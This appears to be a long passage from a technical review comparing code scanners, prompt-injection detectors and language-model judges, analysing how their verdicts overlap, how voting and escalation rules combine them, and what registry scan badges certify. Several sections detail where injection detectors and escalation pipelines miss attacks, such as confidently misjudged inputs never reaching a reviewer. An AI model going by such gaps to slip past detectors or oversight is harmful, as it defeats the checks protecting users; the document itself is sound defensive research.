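All four scanners can find only what they have rules for. They label most findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covers only some of the 25 weakness types that MITRE, the catalogue's publisher, ranks as most dangerous.

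### Equal totals, different programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The programs came from 108 tasks, each designed to elicit one type of weakness. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task targeted. A second reviewer checked 108 of the programs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.94.

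The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep passed 60%. Comparing those totals would overstate Semgrep's accuracy, because it matched the reviewers' label on only 65% of programs. CodeQL passed 80% and matched on 61%, the same rate that a scanner would have achieved by passing every program.

The table gives the published recall and precision for each scanner and for the two combined. If "both" means that both scanners flagged the program, the figures for "either" follow from the others. The recall is 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%.

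| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% | 76% | about 50% |
| Flawed programs caught, of about 421 | 143 | 227 | 126 | 244 |
| Secure programs flagged, of about 659 | 70 | 210 | 40 | 240 |

Semgrep's total came out right because its errors cancelled. It missed about 194 flawed programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones.

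Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raises recall by only four points, and the pair still misses 42% of the flaws. If the scanners caught flaws independently, they would both catch about 18% of them (0.34 × 0.54), but the actual overlap is 30%. The same flaws tend to be easy for both scanners, and this kind of dependence undermines estimates that assume conditional independence.

One flaw both scanners missed was in code meant to redirect users only to a trusted website. The code checked the address against a pattern, but an attacker could pass the check by putting the trusted name before an @ sign and a hostile site after it. Finding the flaw requires working out which addresses the pattern lets through, which neither scanner did.

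The published figures are not quite consistent. The recall and precision imply that Semgrep matched the reviewers on about 63% of programs and CodeQL on about 68%, which reverses their published order. The number of false alarms is also uncertain, because both scanners often reported weaknesses other than the one the reviewers were looking for, and nobody checked whether those reports were correct.

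*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example, which uses attacks instead of reviewers. The paper uses BaxBench, a set of tasks for writing small web applications that testers then try to exploit. Semgrep flagged 34.1% of the applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and attacks succeeded against 32.1%.

Those similar totals also cover different programs. Of the 166 applications that worked, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 57, and 22 of those were exploitable. Choosing 57 at random would have found about 23 exploitable ones. The most common flag came from a Semgrep rule against servers that accept connections from any network address, but the task required servers to do this.

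### One scanner's flags inside another's

In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 4,152 Python programs written by six models. Bandit flagged 515 programs. Semgrep flagged 363, all of which Bandit also flagged.

| Weakness the task was meant to elicit | Bandit flags | Semgrep also flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 410 | 315 |
| Command injection | 65 | 48 |
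| Path traversal (access to files outside a permitted folder) | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 515 | 363 |

The Jaccard overlap is 0.70. Kappa is about 0.81, which is the highest value possible with those totals and far higher than for any scanner pair on ClawHub.

Shared rules explain much of this agreement. Lunghi and colleagues note that both scanners flag certain well-known calls, including those that run system shell commands and those to Python's pickle module, which can execute hidden code when it loads a file. The models usually loaded stored data with pickle, so most of the agreement in *SecDrift* comes from two similar rules matching the same call. A second flag of this kind adds little evidence, much like a second detection from a related antivirus engine.

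Despite their high agreement, both scanners missed many flaws. The tasks covered six other weakness types, for which neither scanner flagged any program. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran both reviewed 90 of these programs, 15 of each type, and found 24 vulnerable. Fourteen of the 15 programs that build web pages allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. Seven of the 15 cryptography programs were too weak. The reviewers initially disagreed on 15 of the 90 programs, mostly about these two types.

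If the programs were spread evenly over the nine weakness types, about 2,770 of them belonged to the six unflagged types. At the rate the reviewers found, about 740 of those were vulnerable, with a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 1,000. The scanners probably missed at least as many vulnerable programs as they flagged.

The same nesting appears with CodeQL in place of Semgrep. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, chose Bandit and CodeQL because Bandit matches patterns while CodeQL follows data through a program. They counted a program as weak if either scanner flagged it. Across four versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B wrote 1,291 valid programs, and Bandit flagged 911 of them. The published percentages imply that adding CodeQL raised the total only to 917, so Bandit accounts for almost all of the combined rate. Manual review again found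 weaknesses that both scanners had missed, including database queries that a user could control.

Nesting depends on the programs as well as the scanners. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 34.1% of DeepSeek's applications and Bandit flagged 0.8%, so nearly all of Semgrep's flags were on programs that Bandit passed. Semgrep's network-address rule produced its most common flag. That rule had nothing to match in *SecDrift* because the tasks asked for functions rather than servers. Bandit's low rate is harder to explain because Bandit has a similar rule. When Lunghi and colleagues gave models Bandit's reports, the models changed the network address and nearly all the applications stopped working.

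### Agreement by silence

Scanners also agree when they miss the same flaws. Blain and Noiseux (2026) report an extreme case in *Broken by Default*. Their scanner, COBALT, used the Z3 solver to prove flaws in 90 programs. Six widely used tools, including Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL, all missed the flaws in the same 88.

Z3 takes a set of mathematical conditions and searches for values that satisfy them all. If it finds some, they prove that the conditions can hold together. COBALT uses it on code such as this common line in C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers:

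`malloc(n * sizeof(int))`

Each number takes 4 bytes, so the program needs 4 × n bytes to store n of them. A 32-bit calculation can hold values only up to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps around to zero. COBALT uses Z3 to search for an n that makes the result smaller than n. One answer is n = 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. Four times that is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes and may then write more than a billion numbers into them.

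The proof shows that the calculation overflows for some n, but not that anyone can supply that n. Z3 could choose any 32-bit value, but the rest of a real program might never pass more than 100. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a typical 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, and no positive 32-bit n can make it overflow. Python's integers don't overflow at all, so the 22 Python programs among the 90 must involve a different condition.

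Blain and Noiseux describe the findings as proven exploitable, a stronger claim than the proof supports. They also built test programs for seven selected findings and confirmed faults in six. Those tests show what happens when a program receives a dangerous input, but the researchers supplied that input themselves.

CodeQL flagged none of the 90. Its overflow rules generally look for a known unsafe pattern or a path from an untrusted source, such as a network message, to the risky calculation. A short function that receives n from an unknown caller has no such source. Semgrep's two hits were accidental, because its rule flagged strcat, an unsafe text-copying function, elsewhere in the same code. COBALT could be correct that some value causes an overflow, and the other tools could still be correct not to flag it if only overflows that an outsider can cause should count.

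The test also favours COBALT because all 90 flaws are ones that COBALT had found. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes it. The test can therefore show what other scanners miss but not what COBALT misses. The wider set of 250 programs shows how much the overlap between scanners depends on the sample. Semgrep flagged 16 of those programs and Bandit flagged 5, and the published totals imply that they had only two in common. In *SecDrift*, however, every Semgrep flag was also a Bandit flag.

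SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with security tests that don't depend on any scanner, provides better evidence that scanners can miss the same flaws. Lunghi and colleagues found that 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one of these tests, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the failures. Many of the flaws, such as a missing check on who may perform an action, have no recognisable pattern in the code. Scanner rules can match a dangerous call more easily than they can detect missing code.

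Scanners did much better in some smaller checks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs, with a recall of 90.5%. In *RedCoder* (2025), CodeGuru and one human reviewer agreed on whether the code was vulnerable in 18 of 20 conversations.

The 90.5% recall depends on how the researchers chose the 40 programs. CodeQL had flagged half of them, and inspection confirmed 19 of the 20 flags and found flaws in two of the 20 unflagged programs. If CodeQL had flagged only 20 of every 100 programs, as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the same error rates would give a recall of 19 ÷ (19 + 8), or about 70%. That is still twice the 34% they measured. The benchmark's designers had inspected its CodeQL rules by hand and had two errors corrected, so a better match between rules and tasks may explain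 much of the remaining gap.

### Published rates of insecure AI code

Each row of this table gives the share of one set of programs that each scanner flagged and the share that another method judged insecure.

| Programs | CodeQL | Semgrep | Bandit | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1,080 programs | 20% | 40% | not run | Reviewers: 39% |
| DeepSeek on BaxBench | not run | 34.1% | 0.8% | Attacks: 32.1% |
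| DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | not run | 2.9% | 2.9% | Security tests: 66.7% |
| DeepSeek on RiskyPy | not run | 90.0% | 90.0% | Language-model judge: 45.7% |
| Five models in *Broken by Default* | not run on all | 6.4% | 2.0% | COBALT: 64.8% |

In the first row, GPT-4o's code is rated insecure about a fifth or two fifths of the time, depending on the scanner. In the next three rows, Semgrep's rate for DeepSeek ranges from 2.9% to 90.0%. RiskyPy includes only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, which partly explains its high rate. Its judge is also only a rough standard, since two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on just 33.

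Scanner-based rates are common in research. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used automated tools to evaluate the code, and four of those involved no manual inspection.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tested how far two scanners can replace each other. They trained a model to write safer code, using CodeGuru's results as part of the training reward. They then compared CodeGuru with CodeQL on code written by four other models. Amazon, which makes CodeGuru, funded the work. The last column comes from the paper's main evaluation, which also used CodeGuru on the secure-coding tasks of the same benchmark, CyberSecEval.

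| Model | CodeQL | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 27.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 32.1% |

The two scanners give similar rates and rank the four models in the same order, which gives some support to studies that only compare models. But the totals don't show whether the scanners flagged the same programs, so the share of Claude Sonnet 4's programs that at least one scanner flagged could be anywhere from 6.1% to 12.0%.

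The types of weakness found suggest that the two scanners flagged many different programs. CodeQL's most frequent finding was an assigned value that the program never uses, with 26 cases. CodeGuru's was weak cryptography, with 51 cases against CodeQL's 10. Liu and colleagues report that CodeGuru detected 11 of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types and CodeQL detected 4. Some of that lead comes from labelling, because CodeGuru attaches three CWE numbers to one kind of command-injection finding, and two of the three are on MITRE's list.

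Their examples of CodeGuru's better judgement are also debatable. In one, CodeGuru flagged a program for using SHA-1, an outdated method of scrambling text, and CodeQL passed it. The task explicitly required SHA-1, to build a label rather than protect a password. In the other, CodeGuru flagged a file that the program might never close, but the file has to stay open to stop a second copy of the program from running.

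The largest discrepancy is between the two CodeGuru columns. Rates in the main evaluation are 5 to 46 times those in the other column, and o4-mini ranks worst instead of second best. The paper does not explain the difference. Naming the scanner and the benchmark is evidently not enough to make a rate reproducible, and a study also needs to report which programs and findings it counted.

A falling flag rate may not mean safer code either, especially if developers use the scanner to improve the code. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues gave models feedback from Semgrep or Bandit in several ways. The share of working programs without flags rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but only two showed a significant gain in programs that both worked and were secure according to the judge.

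*PurpCode*'s gains carried over to CodeQL, a scanner that was not part of its reward. On a benchmark that uses CodeQL, training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's share of secure code from 29.2% to 94.8%. On CWEval, which also runs the programs and requires them to work, the share of successful answers rose only from 40% to 48%.

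## Ways of combining conflicting verdicts

A registry that runs several scanners needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of scanners. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and the counts from Holzbauer and colleagues give these totals under different rules:

| Rule | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scanner flags | 8,402 | 31.0% |
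| At least two flag | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| A majority (three or more) flags | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four flag | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five flag | 33 | 0.1% |

### What each rule assumes

| Rule | Who or what decides | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | One flag is enough | Scanners look for different risks, and false alarms are cheap |
| All flags | Every scanner must flag | Scanners answer one question, and a false alarm does serious harm |
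| Majority | More than half must flag | Scanners answer one question, are similarly accurate and err separately |
| Count threshold | A chosen number must flag | There are many scanners, and labelled samples to set the number |
| Weighted vote | More accurate scanners count for more | Labelled samples show how accurate each scanner is |
| Language-model adjudicator | A model reads the results and other evidence | Context matters, and people check a sample of the decisions |
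| Escalation | A person decides the uncertain cases | Uncertain cases are few, and reviewers are more accurate than scanners |

The choice between an "any flag" rule and a majority rule depends largely on what the scanners check for. A majority rule makes sense only when they all check for the same problem. If one scanner looks for malware and another for undisclosed behaviour, a skill with either problem is bad, but there is no reason to expect both scanners to flag it, so a majority rule would discard correct flags.

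Majority voting helps only if the scanners make different mistakes. If three scanners are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, it is still right only 80% of the time.

Bragança and colleagues built versions of their Android dataset with different thresholds for how many engines had to flag an app before it was labeled malware, and trained a classifier on each. Requiring more engines made the malware labels more trustworthy but significantly reduced recall.

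### "Any flag" on the ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang did not test combined rules in their audit of ClawHub skills, but the effect of "any flag" follows from their published figures. The reviewers judged that about 107 of the 276 skills in the pool needed attention, and these count as bad here. At least one scanner flagged 122 skills. Of the other 154, 24.16% by weight were bad, or about 37. Therefore:

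sensitivity = (107 − 37) ÷ 107 = 65%

specificity = (154 − 37) ÷ 169 = 69%

The exact result of a majority vote depends on overlaps that Xiong and Zhang did not publish, but the totals limit it to a range.

| Rule | Bad skills caught, of 107 | Harmless skills flagged, of 169 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner alone | 65 | 32 | 61% | 81% |
| Any flag | 70 | 52 | 65% | 69% |
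| Majority | 23 to 45 | 7 to 14 | 21% to 42% | 92% to 96% |

Adding the other two scanners to the language-model scanner catches about five more bad skills and raises about 20 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a bad skill does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

If the three scanners were conditionally independent, the "any flag" rule would have a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 66%. It would have missed about 24 bad skills instead of 37, so the scanners miss the same skills more often than independent scanners would. Some of this overlap may arise because the scanners share information, if the language-model scanner is ClawScan and reads the others' results first.

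The "any flag" rule looks much worse when bad skills are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills (1%) are bad. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the rule would catch 65 of them and flag about 3,050 harmless skills, for a precision of about 2%. The language-model scanner alone would reach about 3%. Compared with that scanner alone, using all three would add nearly 300 false alarms for each additional bad skill caught.

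These figures are uncertain because the sample has only 180 skills. Rough 95% intervals for "any flag" are 56% to 74% for sensitivity and 63% to 75% for specificity, which puts precision between about 1.5% and 3%. The pool also does not represent the whole registry, but the registry's totals lead to a similar conclusion. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills with complete results. If 1% of the 61,990 were bad and "any flag" caught every one, its precision would still be only 2.6%.

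### How flags accumulate in larger units

"Any flag" also becomes stricter as the thing it judges gets larger. If each part of an artifact has a chance p of a flag, and the flags are independent, the chance that an artifact with n parts has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Only 19.3% of the skills on Skills.sh are flagged, but 45.9% of the repositories are, because one flagged skill is enough to flag a repository. If each skill had an independent 19.3% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills would have a 47% chance of at least one flag, and one with ten skills an 88% chance. The average repository has about seven skills, and if all were that size, 79% would be flagged. The observed share is lower because repositories vary in size and flags may cluster in some of them.

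Skills with more than 1,000 installations have a below-average flag rate (16.2%), but their repositories have an above-average one (61.4%). A user who saw only the repository figures would conclude that popular projects are more dangerous.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that read many tool outputs. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard each wrongly flagged about 30% of outputs, but ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of tasks and PIGuard 59.8%. PIGuard would have stopped fewer because more of its false alarms fell within the same tasks. The false-positive rate per output alone does not predict how often users will be interrupted.

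### Measured results of voting

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested voting among detectors of prompt injections aimed at AI agents that browse the web. Five detectors read 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages of text, and five others examined 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. In each cell, the share of attacks caught comes first and the share of harmless items flagged second:

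| Rule | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.6% / 0.1% | 38.1% / 0.2% |
| Any flag | 30.8% / 1.7% | 49.8% / 13.8% |
| Majority | 5.9% / 0.0% | 1.2% / 0.0% |

PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction, was the best detector on text. It caught 274 attacks and raised three false alarms. When the other four detectors were added under the "any flag" rule, the combination caught 31 more attacks and raised 43 more false alarms.

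The majority rule did badly because two of the five text detectors flagged no attacks, so a majority required all three of the others to agree. According to counts derived from the published rates, the detectors raised 546 correct flags on 305 attacks, and no two of them wrongly flagged the same harmless passage. Requiring only two flags would therefore have caught 183 attacks instead of 58, with no false alarms, though PromptArmor alone still caught far more. No detector flagged the other 686 attacks, many of which contain no explicit instruction, so no rule could have caught them.

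Adding a scanner can also change nothing. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, ran three scanners on files that store machine-learning models, some of which can run hidden code when loaded. The test files were artificial and fell into 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups. One scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious groups and 60 of the harmless ones. Adding the other two scanners under the "any flag" rule, which can never remove a false alarm, left both numbers unchanged.

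A different rule would have used the same results better. ModelScan, another of the three, finished its analysis on only 67 of the 135 groups, but was right on all 67. A registry that accepted ModelScan's verdict when there was one and otherwise used ModelAudit's would still catch all 70 malicious groups, with 20 false alarms instead of 60. This rule was chosen with the correct answers already known, so it would need a test on new files. But it shows that a scanner whose vote is worthless can still be valuable as a first choice or as a backup.

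*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) takes a related approach to prompt injection, choosing detectors separately for each input. It found that some detectors miss attacks inside long structured text, while another raises false alarms on ordinary inputs, and a fixed vote does not account for these differences.

### Weighted votes

A weighted vote can take account of differences in accuracy. One method starts with the odds that a skill is bad and multiplies them by a factor for each verdict. For a flag, the factor is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For a pass, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. The ClawHub audit gives these factors:

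| Scanner | Factor for a flag | Factor for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Static analysis | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| VirusTotal | 1.6 | 0.89 |

The starting odds in the pool are 107 to 169, or 0.63. If only VirusTotal flags a skill, the odds become 0.63 × 1.6 × 0.48 × 0.82, or about 0.4, a probability of 29%. The probability is 56% if only static analysis flags it, and 60% if only the language-model scanner does. With a cut-off of 50%, the weighted vote therefore flags a skill whenever either of those two scanners does, and VirusTotal's verdict never changes the outcome.

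At a base rate of 1%, three flags raise the probability that a skill is bad to only 20%. A registry could reasonably send such a skill to a reviewer, but removing it automatically would usually be a mistake. The method also assumes conditional independence, which does not hold for these scanners. It predicts that 18% of the skills with no flags are bad, whereas the audit found 24%.

These weights come from human labels. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates them from the verdicts alone, but its independence assumption can't be checked from those verdicts. Salem and colleagues describe an earlier system that was built from VirusTotal reports on about 280,000 programs and gave more weight to engines with consistent verdicts. Consistency is a risky substitute for accuracy, as Avast-Mobile's year of unbroken passes shows.

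Data programming also treats scanners as noisy sources and combines their verdicts into estimated labels. Developers can then train a new model to predict those labels from the artifacts' contents. Koc and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts of ClawHub's scanners this way as a first baseline. People would still need to check the combined labels, because errors the scanners share would pass into the new model.

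Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much weighting helps when voters share errors. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three datasets test reasoning about short texts, with labels based on the majority of 100 people, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. None of this is security work, but the voting problem is the same. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

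| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent voters | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting the verdicts hardly changed the results, and on three of the datasets the best single model beat every combination. Finding that model requires labelled examples, as does weighting by measured accuracy.

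Kohli summarises the shared errors as an effective number of votes. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

On MNLI, ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could never raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

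Newer and more accurate models don't solve this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three judges together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

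Independence alone is not enough either. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three. *SLMJury* (2026) likewise found that the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples before using it on new data. They trained a program to make that choice from 100 labelled examples. On eight new datasets about factual accuracy, it chose a plain majority vote every time.

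### New evidence instead of another vote

However many scanners read the same files, their combined verdict can't be better than that of a perfect reader of those files. Another antivirus engine would not have found the malware in the "Yahoo Finance" skill, because the malware was in a separate download. Running the skill or opening the download provides evidence that none of the earlier scanners had.

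Truong-Le and colleagues measured this effect with their own detection system. Language models read the same test skills each time and issued a verdict on each, with or without two additional sources of evidence. One was a list of alerts from static rules. The other was a record of what happened when an AI agent tried to use the skill in a sandbox, including commands, network connections and changed files.

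They scored the results by F1, which is high only if both precision and sensitivity are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static alerts | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Contents and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

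The sandbox record reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a cut-off can't do. Without the record, adding static alerts, which come from the same files the models had already read, made the system miss 26 more malicious skills. With the record, adding the alerts helped it catch five more without missing any it had caught before. This gain, from one run, is weak evidence, since a difference that one-sided would arise by chance about one time in 16.

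The sandbox record reflects a model's judgement as well as the skills' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the skills under instructions to skip anything dangerous and note why. A skipped step that could be traced to the skill's files could score at least 85 out of 100, far above the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second, capable model reading the skill and recognising an attack. To separate this effect from that of the observed behaviour, researchers could give the system only the recorded system calls, network traffic and file changes.

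*WAInjectBench* tested the same model, GPT-4o, on two kinds of evidence from attacks that use fake pop-up windows. GPT-4o caught 2 of 216 attacks when PromptArmor gave it the text of the pop-ups, and 163 when Liu and colleagues showed it screenshots of the pages instead. The prompts also differed, but the gain is so large that it probably comes mostly from seeing the window. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless screenshots.

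More evidence does not always produce a better verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues' system flagged a harmless skill called research-lookup, whose instructions install a tool by downloading and running a script. The sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and the system's report described the installation step as benign in one finding but as remote code execution in another. The final verdict was malware, with a score of 92.

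### ClawHub's language-model adjudicator

The language model that issues ClawHub's final verdicts often departs from a simple vote, according to counts from Koc and colleagues. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, the model called 15,273 (43%) clean. It also called 5,383 of the 31,853 unflagged skills suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | Flagged skills | Called clean by the adjudicator |
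|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 35% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 31% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 41% |

The model called 206 skills malicious, including 50 (24.3%) that no scanner had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute those 50 verdicts to origin, metadata and moderation history. If that is right, the model adds evidence that the scanners lack, which is the best argument for using one as an adjudicator. But the model could be wrong about some of the 50, and neither the scan results nor its stated confidence can settle whether it is.

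Agreement between the adjudicator and SkillSpector is especially hard to interpret. Both could be recognising real problems, but the adjudicator was given SkillSpector's findings and may have followed them. Because both use language models, they could also make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with judges from different companies. Koc and colleagues treat this circularity as a reason to study disagreement between scanners instead of agreement with the adjudicator's verdict.

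Two experiments would help separate these explanations. ClawHub could measure how much the adjudicator relies on SkillSpector by rerunning it without SkillSpector's results, or with results from another skill, and counting how many verdicts change. People would then have to label the skills on which the adjudicator and SkillSpector agree, without seeing either result, to find the errors both make.

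Until then, testing SkillSpector against the adjudicator's verdicts would favour it over scanners that work differently. A new scanner trained on those verdicts would have the same advantage. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can serve as ground truth, and the same caution applies to a model that receives the votes as input.

### Escalation to people

A registry can avoid choosing between conflicting verdicts by sending the disputed cases to reviewers. On ClawHub, they would have to review 23,702 skills, which would take nearly 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers could correct the false alarms among these skills, but they would never see the bad skills that all three scanners passed. In the audit pool, even perfect reviewers who read all 122 flagged skills would miss about 37 of the pool's 107 bad skills.

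The same weakness appears when a single detector decides what to escalate. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors that pass their most uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. On 47,611 inputs, the share of missed attacks fell to 1% only when the detectors passed on about 92% of inputs. At that point, the system wrongly flagged 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

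Uncertainty was a poor guide to which inputs to escalate because the detectors were often confident when they were wrong. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 1.1%, so those attacks were among the last to reach the reviewer. The reviewer also had a very cautious cut-off, which had flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in an earlier calibration. The test set was 88% attacks, so a real service would need a different share of escalations. A more accurate reviewer would raise fewer false alarms, but it couldn't correct confident mistakes that never reached it.

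Truong-Le and colleagues' system can also refer a skill to a human reviewer if three rounds of analysis leave it unresolved. It never did so during the test, although 17 of its 140 verdicts were wrong. Reviewers therefore also need to see skills that raised no doubt or disagreement, such as a random sample of those that every scanner passed.

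## What a scan result can certify

However a registry combines its scanners' verdicts, users often see the outcome as one word on a badge, such as "Pass" or "Verified". People can interpret that word as four different claims, but scan records can establish only two.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Someone scanned this exact file | A hash of the scanned file that matches the user's copy |
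| Named scanners raised no flag | Each scanner's stored result, with its version and date |
| The file is safe | Scans can make this more likely but can't establish it |
| The file will stay safe | A scan gives almost no evidence about later changes |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so a user whose copy has the same hash as the scanned file can be confident that the two are identical. A matching name is much weaker evidence, because publishers can put new content under an old name.

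The ClawHub audit shows how hard it is to link scan results to files afterwards. Xiong and Zhang accepted a skill only if its latest version in June matched the one in an archive from 20 March, with the same size and hash for every file. Only 276 of 61,990 skills qualified, and the scan results for the rest could not be tied to archived files. That count does not measure how often skills change, because about half the listings were newer than the archive. The registry's change history, one of the study's sources, also stopped being public while the study was under way, which is a good reason to store the hash with the result.

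A pass lowers the chance that an artifact is bad. The hypothetical scanner with 80% sensitivity passed 935 artifacts, four of them bad, so a pass reduced the probability from 2% to 0.4%. At the rates the ClawHub audit measured for VirusTotal, a pass would reduce it only from 2% to 1.8%, though that audit covered concerns besides malware. The audit's reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

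Certifying that a skill will stay safe is even harder. An unchanged skill can become dangerous if it downloads a program from a web address and someone replaces that program. Scanners also change their verdicts on unchanged files, as VirusTotal's engines did throughout a year of daily scans.

### What current schemes check

After ClawHub scans a new skill, ClawScan produces a verdict and a skill card, a document that describes the skill. The last step would be a digital signature, which lets users check who approved a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. At the end of May 2026, Koc and colleagues described signing as proposed but not yet implemented.

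NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes as "NVIDIA-Verified". NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* gives each step its own question. Leaving out a check for duplicates, the steps are:

| Step | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector scan | Is the skill safe to run? | Scan report |
| Trial with AI agents | Does the skill improve their work? | Scores with and without the skill |
| Skill card | What does it do, and who owns it? | The author's description, after review |
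| Signature | Are these the reviewed files? | A signature file that users can check |

A scan report can't fully answer the question in the first row. The label also doesn't guarantee a report without findings, because a publisher can record why a high-risk finding is acceptable instead of fixing it. The signature covers every file in the skill's folder, but the scan leaves out some folders, including the evaluation material, so a valid signature can cover a file that SkillSpector never scanned. NVIDIA's signing guide, by contrast, calls for publishers to scan the complete folder.

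Users also have to check the signature properly. The checking program has an option to ignore unsigned files. If it is on, an attacker could add a script to a signed folder and the check would still succeed. NVIDIA recommends leaving the option off unless there is a documented reason for extra files.

Anthropic uses Claude to scan add-ons for Claude when someone uploads or edits them. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, each scan returns one of three results. "Fail" means Claude detected malicious content, and "warn" means it could not fully verify the add-on. "Pass" means it found no sign that the add-on was built to misuse its access, but a pass "isn't a guarantee that a skill is safe in every respect".

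An employee who sees no warning banner on a skill can't tell whether it passed, was never scanned, or failed and got an exemption, although administrators can look up the result. A skill that passes installs without any message. Skills that an organisation had before it turned scanning on keep working unscanned, and skills that users create with Claude aren't scanned either. When an administrator allows a blocked skill, its warning banner disappears for everyone with access.

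Anthropic also stores results, so uploading the same files again returns the earlier answer. This is fast, but users can't find out whether a fresh scan would agree with the first one. Anthropic handles exemptions more strictly, since each one applies to a single version and Claude runs a new scan on the next.

Only organisations on Enterprise plans get these scans. Those plans start at 20 seats, while teams of two can use the add-on marketplace (Novaknown, *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check*, 2026). Microsoft scans and signs every extension in the marketplace for its code editor, VS Code. If it later blocks an extension, it also uninstalls it from users' machines. Uninstalling can't guarantee that a file will stay safe, but it limits the harm when a pass turns out to be wrong.

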